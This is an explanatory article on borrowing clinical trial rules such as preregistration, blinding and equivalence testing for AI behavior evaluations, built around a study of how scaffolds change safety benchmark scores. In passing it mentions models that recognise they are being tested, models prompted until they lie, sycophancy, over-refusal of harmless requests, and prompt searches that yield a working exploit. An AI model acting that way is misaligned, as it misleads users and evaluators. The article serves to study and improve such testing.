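# Clinical trial methods in the evaluation of AI behavior

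## What clinical trials guard against and how AI behavior is tested

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people. An AI behavior evaluation gives an AI model set tasks or situations and scores what it does. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, reply in text and can increasingly operate other software. Both kinds of study use a limited number of observations to support a general claim, such as that a drug prevents malaria or that a model will not help with a cyberattack. The people who run them often have a stake in the answer. Medical researchers have assigned treatments at random for more than 75 years and have added other defenses against error in that time. In AI, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark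 Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency.

### A randomized trial in steps

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains a checklist for trial reports that medical journals around the world endorse. Several of its examples come from one trial of drugs to prevent malaria in pregnancy, with about 1,550 women in each of three groups.

A trial team first writes a protocol that specifies who may take part, what each group will receive, what the team will measure and how it will analyze the data. A computer or a table of random numbers then assigns each participant to a group, or arm. If doctors chose, they might knowingly or unknowingly steer healthier patients toward the new drug, making it look better than it is. Random allocation prevents this bias, provided that the person enrolling a participant cannot find out the next assignment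 beforehand. Any remaining difference between the arms at the start is due to chance, and the team can use probability theory to calculate how large such a difference is likely to be.

The treatment arm receives the new treatment, and the control arm receives what it is being compared with, such as a placebo or the usual care. In the malaria trial, the control arm took the standard drug, sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine. One treatment arm took a newer combination, and the other took the newer combination plus an antibiotic. The published description specifies even the number of tablets, such as three in a single dose for a course of the standard drug, so that another clinic could repeat the treatment.

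The protocol also names a primary outcome, the one measure used to judge the trial's result. In the malaria trial, the newer combination reduced clinical malaria, infections visible under the microscope and infections of the placenta. But the primary outcome was a composite of bad pregnancy outcomes, and on that the old drug did better than both newer regimens. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success. To prevent this, the protocol has to define the outcome narrowly. For example, "depression" is too broad, but a protocol could specify "the proportion of participants whose score on a named depression scale has fallen by at least half, eight weeks after allocation".

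In the analysis, the team compares the arms and, as is usually recommended, counts every participant in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, even if they stopped taking the tablets. People who stop taking a drug tend to differ from those who continue, so excluding them would undo the randomization. The team then reports the result for each arm, the size of the difference and the harms.

### Five safeguards and the errors they address

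Preregistration is a time-stamped record of hypotheses, methods and planned analysis that researchers make before the data exist. It guards against changing these after seeing the results. It also separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for new claims in the data. In medicine the record is kept in a public register, so outsiders can notice when a trial's results never appear. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that its members would consider only trials registered before enrolling their first participant. AI evaluators sometimes use the word for a weaker requirement. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, defines preregistration as documenting,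 reviewing and approving the experiments before work on the model begins, but does not require a public record.

Blinding keeps participants, assessors or analysts unaware of who received which treatment. Benjamin Franklin, often credited with its first scientific use, exposed mesmerism, a fashionable healing technique, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. Blinding guards against bias from expectations. A patient who knows she has the new drug may report less pain, an assessor may score her generously, and an analyst may choose the time point that makes the drug look best. Blinding matters much more for subjective outcomes like pain than for objective ones like death.

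Some results hold only in the place where they were obtained. Hopewell and colleagues note that, in American insurance records on 167,208 people who had coronary stents fitted, patients fared better with doctors and hospitals that did the procedure often. Multisite replication, in which several independent teams run the same protocol, guards against mistaking a local result for a general one. A multicentre trial, in which one team coordinates many hospitals, guards against this only partly, because the place varies but the same people stay in charge.

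A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a study report must disclose. CONSORT, the guideline for randomized trials, has 30 items. It is meant to prevent omissions, because a reader cannot judge an allocation method that the report never describes. It does not certify the quality of the trial, since a team can report a bad trial completely.

Most trials are too small and too short to reveal rare or late harms, so registers of adverse events go on collecting reports once a treatment is in general use. An adverse event is any harm that occurs during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. This broad definition stops researchers from quietly deciding which harms count. Trials do catch common harms. The malaria trial, for example, recorded 4 vomiting events on the standard drug, 41 on the newer combination and 71 with the antibiotic added.

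### The parts of an AI evaluation

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports a small evaluation whose parts are easy to separate. It tests for anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. For example, people who have just heard "5,000 kilometers" tend to guess a greater length for a river than people who have heard "500".

The first detail to specify is the model version. Vaccaro used nine models from three families. A brand name is too vague because it may cover several versions. Even the exact version may not be enough, because companies that host the same model can run it with different limits or in a compressed form, which can change what it can do.

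The test items are the individual questions or situations, here five estimation questions. The prompt is the text that presents an item to the model. Vaccaro tested every model under three conditions (a humanlike persona, an incentive and no framing) and also varied how the anchor appeared.

A model may be tested with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, steps or helper models. An estimation question hardly needs a scaffold, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network does. The score on such a test measures the combined performance of the model and its scaffold.

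A language model picks each next piece of text partly by chance, so evaluators give it each test item several times. A sampling setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero does not remove all variation, because the way a provider groups incoming requests can also change the output.

A scoring rule turns replies into scores. A few lines of code are enough to score multiple-choice answers. For open-ended replies, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The International Network advises checking a sample of the judge's scores against human ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scoring rule could create or reverse an apparent safety effect.

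Finally, the reported score depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of item in 30% of independent attempts, and the evaluator allows five attempts at each item. The average score is 30%. If one success in five is enough, the score is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If at least three of the five must succeed, it is about 16%. All three scores describe the same behavior, so a reported 83% is of little use to readers without the rule that produced it.

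### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when helped to do its best. A propensity evaluation tests how often a model behaves in a certain way under stated conditions. Mixing them up leads to wrong conclusions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. It may do badly at persuasion tasks, but the low score wouldn't show that it lacks skill.

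In a capability evaluation, a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad, so evaluators adjust prompts, tools and settings to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. To keep this tuning from inflating the score, the International Network suggests exploring on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and saving the remaining 20–30% for the final score. In a propensity evaluation, the same effort would distort the measurement. A prompt refined until the model lies shows that the model can lie, but not how often it lies to ordinary users.

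Capabilities and propensities also require different evidence. One verified success is strong evidence that a model has a capability, but a propensity is a rate, and low rates are hard to detect. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 100 independent runs will show no misbehavior about 37% of the time.

Methods for measuring propensities are still rough. In a capability test, more ability means a better chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can lead to failure. A financial adviser, for example, can fail by being reckless or by never recommending anything. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore places 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to the need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each item offers one option that fits the task, one that expresses the tendency too strongly and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. A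 language model wrote the items and recorded the range of the scale over which the fitting option should be the right answer. A later model judged the range without seeing that record. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This is decent agreement about what the items are meant to measure, though both models came from the same company, and it does not yet show that the items measure any model's tendencies.

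A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with an alternative such as internet search. The participants are people and the treatment is access to the model, so the study can be run as a randomized trial without adapting the method.

### Chance findings and the freedom to look for them

Two groups will differ a little even if a treatment does nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, researchers often declare a finding when p is below 0.05, which means accepting a 5% false-positive rate. In the long run, one in twenty tests of a useless treatment will look like a success. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the treatment is useless.

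A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. In a trial with newborns that Hopewell and colleagues reproduce, 31.9% of babies who got a treatment early died or still needed oxygen at their due date, compared with 38.2% of those who got it later and selectively. The difference is 6.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 9.9. Such intervals should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 similar studies.

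Both tools assume that the reader knows how many analyses the researchers ran. Take ten independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% false-positive rate. Each one correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95, and all ten find nothing with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. So

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

a 40% chance of at least one "finding" where there is nothing to find.

Ten tests is a realistic number. In *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses*, Remy, Gougeon and colleagues (2026) examined 93 studies that pooled trials of newer blood thinners and counted a median of ten tests per study. The highest count was 67, for which the formula gives 97%. Only two of the 93 studies described any correction. Remy and colleagues stress that the 40% measures exposure to false positives, not the chance that a given conclusion is false. The calculation assumes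 that no real effects exist and that the tests are independent, but outcomes in the same patients are usually correlated.

A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the ten must then reach 0.005, and the overall risk falls back to about 5%. But a reader who sees only one of the ten analyses won't know that a correction is needed.

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices in a study that can be varied until a wanted result appears, such as which outliers to drop, when to stop collecting data, and which measure to call the main one. They are a more common problem than researchers deliberately running ten tests and hiding nine. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that undisclosed flexibility of this kind pushes the real false-positive rate far above the nominal 5%.

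Each part of an AI evaluation involves choices. Vaccaro combined nine models, three framings, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of the anchoring test. In human studies, the strength of anchoring typically falls between 0.3 and 0.6 on an index where zero means no effect. Across the 2,430 versions, the index ranged from below zero, meaning that the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could report humanlike anchoring or none at all by picking a few versions. Some of the spread may reflect real differences in how models anchor, which would be worth knowing. It becomes a problem when a paper reports three models without disclosing that six others were tested.

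### Matching the parts

The patient is the hardest part of a clinical trial to translate to AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 questions to one model, with and without a safety instruction, and treats each question as a patient. Every question can go through both arms, and nothing carries over between them if each run starts a fresh session. Random allocation, which is so important in medicine, is then mostly unnecessary. The result applies to similar questions, but only for that model. If the evaluator treats each model as a patient, the result might apply to models in general, provided the sample is representative. Nine models from three families would be weak evidence for such a general claim.

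Running a test repeatedly does not enlarge its sample of questions. Ten answers to each of 100 questions make 1,000 outputs, but they resemble ten blood pressure readings from each of 100 patients. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of the work.

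| Part of a trial | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A test item, or a model | Loose. The choice decides whether the result extends to similar items or to other models. |
| Treatment | Whatever the evaluator changes: safety training, prompt, scaffold | Close if only one thing changes. Loose when comparing two released models, which differ in many ways at once. |
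| Control arm | The same items without the change | Close. Each item can go through both arms. |
| Dose | Reasoning effort, length limit or number of attempts | Loose. The same setting can mean different things in different models. |
| Assessor | Scoring code, a human grader or an LLM judge | Close for people. Loose for an LLM judge, which may have systematic biases of its own. |
| Site | An independent team running the same protocol | Loose. Different teams may all be querying one company's copy of the model. |
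| Patient's awareness of the treatment | Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested | Loose. A patient guesses which arm she is in; a model may detect that there is a test at all. |
| Side effect | Harmful behavior outside the test's target, or an incident after release | Loose. A trial knows how many people took the drug; incident reports often lack such a total. |

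## The case for adopting trial rules now

Supporters of trial rules point out that a safety score can delay a model's release or allow it to go ahead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, sets capability thresholds that determine how the company may deploy a model. The company running the test usually wants to release the model, and it also chooses the questions, prompt, scaffold and scoring rule and decides which results to publish. Drug companies that test their own products have the same conflict of interest, and medicine has spent decades developing rules to contain it. Supporters think AI evaluators should adopt those rules now, before a run of false results forces them to, as happened in psychology.

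Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that safety claims need stronger evidence than most claims in AI because they are claims that a model will not do something, even when a user pushes it or when it detects that it is being tested. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the 99.9% score. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests could prove a general-purpose system safe. But no clinical trial covers every kind of patient either, and he argues that structured standards of evidence still made claims about treatments more reliable and easier to challenge.

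Current practice is far from this, by Navaie's count. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act compatibly with human values, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but only one met the pilot's standard for transparency. The evidence is weak because Navaie coded all the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication of a result it is just announcing, though it could cite an outside audit.

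### Research norms or conditions for release

The weaker demand is that researchers adopt trial rules as scientific norms. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of the remaining uncertainty. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research against it. Some details of a safety test could help an attacker or a competitor, so the code has four levels of disclosure. The aim is "auditability rather than certification". An outsider should be able to inspect and contest a safety claim, but a good score would not mean that the model is safe. STREAM, a checklist for the reports that developers publish with their models, and Vaccaro's template for preregistering AI experiments have similar aims.

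One weakness of such norms is that a laboratory that adopts them alone takes on the burden of following them and publishes its failed predictions, while its competitors do neither. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, which is why the code is addressed to journals and funders as well as laboratories.

Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* makes a stronger demand. It proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", a central system modeled on the US register of clinical trials. Any organization introducing a new AI product or a major update would have to register it and assess its psychological, ethical and societal impacts before release. A high-risk system could be released only if it met safety and trust thresholds fixed in advance. Hill suggests that small pilots, simulations and studies that follow users over time could be enough, avoiding the cost and length of drug trials.

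Hill's proposal is broader than its name suggests. ClinicalTrials.gov records what researchers plan and find, while the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States. Hill's system would do both jobs, but the one-page proposal does not name a body to set the thresholds or explain how to choose them.

Trial rules need less justification as research norms than as conditions for releasing a product. As research norms, they only have to make evidence easier to judge without too much extra work, because a useless rule just wastes some of researchers' time. A condition of release can keep a useful product off the market or allow a dangerous one to be released, so it also requires tests that measure the right thing and scores stable enough to support a pass threshold. A study can follow every trial rule without meeting either requirement.

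### A safety study run like a trial

The fullest demonstration so far is *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which David Gringras carried out while studying for a public health degree at Harvard. It tests whether a model that scores well when questioned directly still scores well inside a scaffold. Standard safety benchmarks usually test models without a scaffold, even though companies often deploy them inside one.

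Gringras tested six models on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. The models, all current in February 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages describing people from different groups, and sometimes the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. A sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model agrees with an opinion because the user holds it. The last benchmark, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound harmful.

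Each model answered every question directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model works in a loop of thinking, acting and observing before it answers. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer and can send it back for revision. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into smaller questions, separate calls to the model answer them, and a final call combines the results. With 6 models, 4 setups and 2,617 questions, this design gives 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The largest exclusion was Gemini's entire sycophancy set, because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had supplied the answers.

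Before collecting data, Gringras registered four hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public archive: that scaffolds change safety scores, that the change depends on the model, that it depends on the benchmark, and that more complex scaffolds do worse. The registration also contained narrower predictions, several of which were wrong. For example, Gringras predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce cut the share of correct answers from 83.5% to 64.2%. Without the registration, Gringras could easily have presented this drop as the expected result.

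To blind the scoring, software first stripped each answer of traces of the scaffold and of any phrase in which the model named itself, then gave the answer a random code. Gringras kept the key linking codes to scaffolds in a separate file and published a digital fingerprint of that file before scoring, so that any later change to the key would show. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then saw only the question and the cleaned answer and classified the answer as safe or unsafe. For a 10% subsample, the protocol called for judges to guess which scaffold had produced each answer. Guesses no better than chance would suggest that the blinding had worked. Gringras locked the scores before reconnecting them to the scaffolds. The procedure applied only to the XSTest and OR-Bench answers, about 19% of the total. The other three benchmarks are multiple-choice and were scored by a program that compares letters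 with an answer key, so expectations about a scaffold could not bias the scoring.

Intention-to-treat analysis, the medical practice of keeping dropouts in their assigned arm, needed more adapting. In Gringras's study, the equivalent of a dropout is an answer from which the scoring program cannot extract a choice. Gringras counted these answers as unsafe in the main analysis and left them out in a second one. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3% of its direct answers. Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and by 10.7 points if they are left out. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points in the main analysis but raised it by 0.6 in the second.

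The borrowed name is a little misleading because in medicine the method protects random allocation, and this study had none. Counting an unreadable answer as unsafe is a decision about missing data that makes sense for a company whose product has to return a usable answer, but we learn little from it about whether the model has become more biased. It is therefore useful that the study reports the results both ways.

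### One extra failure in 14

Over all models and benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras converts this into a number needed to harm, which in medicine is the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one more of them to be harmed. The calculation is one divided by the difference:

1 / 0.073 ≈ 13.7,

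or about one extra failure for every 14 questions sent through map-reduce instead of directly to the model. For ReAct, which lowered the score by 0.8 points, the same calculation gives about one in 125.

This is easier to understand than an odds ratio, but the figure of 14 applies only to this mix of questions. On TruthfulQA alone it would be about 5, and on XSTest and OR-Bench the score rose under map-reduce. The "harm" here is a failed test item, such as a wrong answer about a common misconception, not an injury to a person.

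The result holds under more than one way of analyzing the data. Gringras drew a specification curve, which is meant to show a result under every reasonable combination of analysis choices. The main version combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, for a total of 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly lowered measured safety in all 18. But the registered plan had listed 29 kinds of choice, so this curve covers only a small part of what an analyst could have varied.

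The 7.3 points are harder to interpret. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options almost never reached the worker calls. In a traced sample, option labels appeared in none of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third, although some of those questions had no options to pass on. Gringras then ran a version that gave every worker the options. On 200 questions, Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, a recovery of 29 of the 32 lost answers, or 91%. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama. The new version also changed the workers' instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of the options.

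Anyone who runs these models this way on these benchmarks should expect the lower score. But at least for Opus, much of the drop seems to have occurred because the model no longer had the full question. Trial rules helped establish that the drop was real, but they did not explain it. A regulator who read "7.3 points less safe" as a change in the model's character would have been misled.

### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

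Suppose an evaluator collects 100 direct answers and 100 answers from a scaffold, and 75 are safe in each group. The observed difference is zero, but if the answers are independent, its 90% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +10 points. The scaffold might therefore lower the share of safe answers by 10 points, and a study this small could not reliably detect it. If a nonsignificant difference counted as evidence of safety, evaluators could make the test easier to pass by collecting fewer answers.

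An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They may claim equivalence only if one test rules out a drop as large as the margin and another rules out a rise that large. With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. In the example above, with a margin of 2 points, the evaluator would need about 2,500 answers in each group even if the observed difference were zero.

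Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 points either way. ReAct's drop of 0.8 points had a 95% interval from −1.2 to −0.2. The interval excludes zero, so the drop is statistically significant (p = 0.017 after a correction for three comparisons). The interval also lies well inside the margin, so ReAct counts as equivalent to direct use. Both results hold because the study was large enough to detect an effect that Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter.

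The paper also illustrates the mistake that equivalence tests prevent. In a side experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores on factual questions about AI were 77% and 76%, which an earlier version of the paper reported as confirmation that the format made no difference. But there were only ten such questions, and the interval for the difference ran from −16 to +15 points. The current version says that equivalence is not established.

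Equivalence on average can also hide a good deal. These are the changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, compared with direct use:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2, equivalent | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3, equivalent | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6, equivalent | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5, equivalent | +6.7 |
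| All four together | −0.8, equivalent | −0.8, equivalent | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold passes overall, yet it lowered the BBQ score by more than 7 points. Most of that drop came from questions where the passage contained the answer. ReAct also passes overall, despite a 5-point drop on XSTest and OR-Bench. Even the 6.7-point improvement under map-reduce is mixed, because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests but Llama's refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

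Gringras chose a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Two more points hardly matter if a model already fails on 30% of questions, but they double its failures if it fails on 2%. When the failure is helping with a weapon, a 2-point margin would be far too wide, since it would tolerate up to 20,000 extra failures in a million requests. Registration makes the margin public and stops the researcher from changing it later, but deciding whether it is sensible still requires a judgment about the harm in question.

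### What the rules did not prevent

The worst error was in the registration. The questions that Gringras first registered as a test of sycophancy instead asked models for facts about AI systems, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. Gringras later added a real sycophancy benchmark and kept the old questions as a control on which scaffolds should have little effect. Registration fixes a plan at a point in time, even if the plan contains the wrong test.

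Gringras also added a sixth model, Mistral, to the five registered ones before unblinding the results. The registered statistical model did not converge (the software could not reach a stable estimate), so Gringras replaced it with a simpler regression that still allows for the same question appearing many times. An earlier version of the paper records a configuration error that gave the scaffolds half the planned answer length.

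Without a public log, such deviations would look like part of the original design. With one, readers can see what to check, although the log does not correct the deviations. Because the data and code are public, a reader who worries about Mistral can rerun the analysis on the five registered models. Another who sees that the scaffolds had too little room can ask whether truncated answers account for some of the failures. The registration is also public, so a skeptic can compare it with the log and find changes that the author left out.

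The log also needs checking. An earlier version of the paper listed as a deviation that ReAct had no tools, but the current version says it had the three simple tools named in the registration. The earlier version called a follow-up experiment confirmatory and said it used fresh questions. The current version says that all 600 questions were already in the main dataset and that the results are only descriptive because the registered tests were not applied. The earlier version also said that no model judged its own answers, but in 663 records from the check on the judge, Opus had scored its own answers. The 7.3-point result did not change after these corrections, but the multi-agent effect went from non-significant to significant.

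The rules borrowed from clinical trials could not catch every error. In a small test of commercial scaffolds, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer. When a reply began "I can determine that...", the program recorded the answer as "I". Fixing this bug shrank the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw replies, after the specification curve had failed to catch it.

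The study also has a conflict of interest that blinding could not remove. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. The main finding holds without Opus, with a map-reduce drop of 5.6 points, or about one extra failure in 18, but the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer significant. Small choices in the software could still favor Opus in ways this check would not detect. Gringras asks for a replication with software built with a different model.

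### Scores that depend on the scorer and the benchmark

The registration proved useful for scoring. The plan named an LLM judge for XSTest and OR-Bench, but an earlier version of the paper instead used a program that looked for keywords typical of refusals. Gringras later returned to the registered method. The two scorers agreed poorly, and the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For instance, it flagged 39.3% of the intermediate calls inside a scaffold as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. It also showed a 14.2-point shift in DeepSeek's behavior on borderline requests, where the judge showed a 3.6-point shift in the opposite direction. The keyword program seems to have misclassified long reasoning by an agent as partial compliance.

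Readers may be suspicious of an author who switches scorers after seeing such different results, but here the registration shows which scorer was supposed to count before there were any results. The registration does not show that the judge is right. A second judge, Opus, agreed with it on 94.7% of the records checked, which is reassuring, though two language models can share a bias.

Gringras also estimated how reliable it would be to combine the four benchmarks into one safety score. The reliability coefficient runs from 0, where the ranking of models mostly reflects which benchmarks and scaffolds the evaluator picked, to 1, where models would keep their relative positions under others of the same kind. The estimate was 0.251, with a wide interval of 0 to 0.879 because it rests on only five models. This does not prove that a combined score is worthless, but it gives no support for basing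 a release on one. Gringras projects that even eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

Separate scores for each benchmark avoid the averaging, but a model's score can still depend on the scaffold, which complicates thresholds of the kind Hill proposes. When used directly, Opus resisted sycophancy on 49.0% of questions and Llama on 11.0%. In map-reduce, Opus fell to 32.2% and Llama rose to 29.8%, while the average over five models barely changed. Opus would therefore meet a 40% threshold when tested directly but miss it in map-reduce, so the rule would also have to specify the scaffold.

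## The case for relying on other methods

A release rule that specified the scaffold would also have to specify the prompt, the sampling settings and the scorer, because each of these can also change the score. Skeptics see this as a sign that AI evaluators would be borrowing from the wrong stage of medical research. By the time a large trial begins, medical researchers have settled on the drug, the dose and the outcome. AI evaluators often don't know yet which behavior to look for or how to measure it. Unlike doctors, they can also repeat a test thousands of times and keep a complete record of every run.

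### Research without a hypothesis

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a debate between two invented philosophers about natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models came from. The philosopher who opposes registration cites a study of multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on many languages. The study found that the model could transfer knowledge between languages, even across scripts, and did so best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand which kind of similarity would matter, and a plan built around the wrong kind would have steered them away from the finding.

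The same character worries that if registered papers look more trustworthy, supervisors will push students toward safe, predictable hypotheses. Registering an idea may also scare off a second team that had the same idea, and the field then loses an independent replication.

Much of this repeats an argument from epidemiology, the study of patterns of disease in populations. A workshop run by a body funded by the chemical industry proposed registering observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning a treatment. Editors of the *Lancet* and the *BMJ* endorsed the idea, but the editors of the journal *Epidemiology* and five commentators resisted it, according to *Preregistration of Epidemiology Protocols*, a commentary that supports registration. Vandenbroucke (2010), in *Preregistration of Epidemiologic Studies*, objected that a randomized trial tests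 the end product of research, which is whether doctors should give a therapy to patients, while most observational studies come much earlier.

Pearce (2010), in *Registration of Protocols for Observational Research Is Unnecessary*, argued that readers should ask how much evidence for a hypothesis existed before a study, not what the investigator had in mind. Researchers apparently discovered by accident that owning a cat may protect against asthma, then confirmed it in data they already had. He also noted that changing a protocol can improve a study, for example when a better laboratory method appears halfway through. Finally, he expected companies to use registration against inconvenient research. Industry critics could attack epidemiologists for failing to register even trivial decisions in advance. An AI developer could do the same to an outside evaluator who reported an unwelcome result.

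Registration doesn't require a ban on exploration, though most of these are good arguments against one. As *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* notes, researchers who register a plan can still run unplanned analyses, and readers can then see which ones were unplanned. *Building transparency and reproducibility into the practice of pharmacoepidemiology and outcomes research* treats registration as valuable for testing whether a treatment works and less critical for exploratory studies. Worry that registration harms exploration also seems fairly rare in psychology. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychology researchers, about 7% named harm to exploratory work as a drawback of registration, and 13% named it as a possible result of making registration mandatory.

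Søgaard and colleagues also assume a slow form of registration, in which reviewers must accept the plan before the project begins. Uploading a time-stamped file takes far less time. They still support registration for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm. They consider most language research low-risk, because a mistake mainly wastes computing and working hours and other researchers soon correct it. They classify legal and medical decision support as high-risk. By that standard, evaluators should register tests used to clear a model for release, but should be free to look for new kinds of failure without registering a plan.

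The timing of registration is a harder problem. A medical team could hardly treat a thousand patients in secret before registering its trial, but an AI evaluator can run a short test privately, look at the answers and then register the results as a prediction. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates with two hypotheses about wounded soldiers. He looks at the soldiers, drops the hypothesis that fails and registers the other. Registering before data collection would prevent this, but researchers in the field mostly reuse existing datasets. For an AI evaluation, the plan would have to predate the evaluator's access to the model or to the test items. An outside evaluator who receives access on a known date can prove this fairly easily, but a developer's own staff can't because they have had the model all along.

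### Searching for the upper bound

If a psychologist tries 50 analyses of pure noise and publishes the best one, the finding is false. But an evaluator who tries 50 prompts and gets one working exploit, a piece of code that breaks into other software, has shown that the model can write one. Showing that it can't would require ruling out every prompt, tool and setting, so that claim becomes more credible as more prompts fail. A plan that allowed only one prompt could make a dangerous model look safe.

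Suppose a prompt succeeds 2% of the time, and the evaluator tries 50 independent variants with the same chance. All 50 fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. So

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

a 64% chance of at least one success. With a single attempt, the evaluator would miss the capability 98 times in 100.

The 64% chance of getting the exploit at least once in 50 prompts helps show whether the model can produce it. It is also roughly the risk from an attacker who is willing to try 50 prompts and can recognize a working exploit. But it is badly misleading as an estimate of how often the model produces the exploit, because a user who asks once has a 2% chance of getting it, which 64% overstates 32-fold. The calculation also assumes that the variants are independent. Fifty rewordings of one prompt may tend to fail together, and if they always did, trying all 50 would reveal no more than trying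 one.

The guidance from the International Network allows this kind of search. An evaluator looking for the upper bound may change the prompt from run to run to reduce refusals or clarify the task, but should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, as well as any settings tried and discarded. In comparisons between models, the scoring has to stay the same, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

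Searching can inflate a score, though. Suppose each of the 50 variants gets 20 attempts and has a true success rate of 2%. There is a 95% chance that at least one variant will succeed twice or more, for an apparent rate of at least 10%. On fresh items, the winner would fall back to about 2%. Evaluators therefore need to hold back items for the final score, and the International Network lists failing to do so among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. This resembles a trial rule, since the evaluator has to fix the final setup before seeing the data used for the final score.

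Evaluators can also abuse the choice of how much to search. An evaluator who wants to report that a model lacks a capability can stop early. If 2% of prompt variants succeed, the chance of finding a success is 18% with ten variants and 98% with 200. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either reporting anything false. A preregistered plan can't name the successful prompt, but it can fix the number of variants, the budget, the tools and when the search ends. The International Network evidently considers iteration compatible with preregistration, because it permits iteration in the same document that describes preregistration as best practice.

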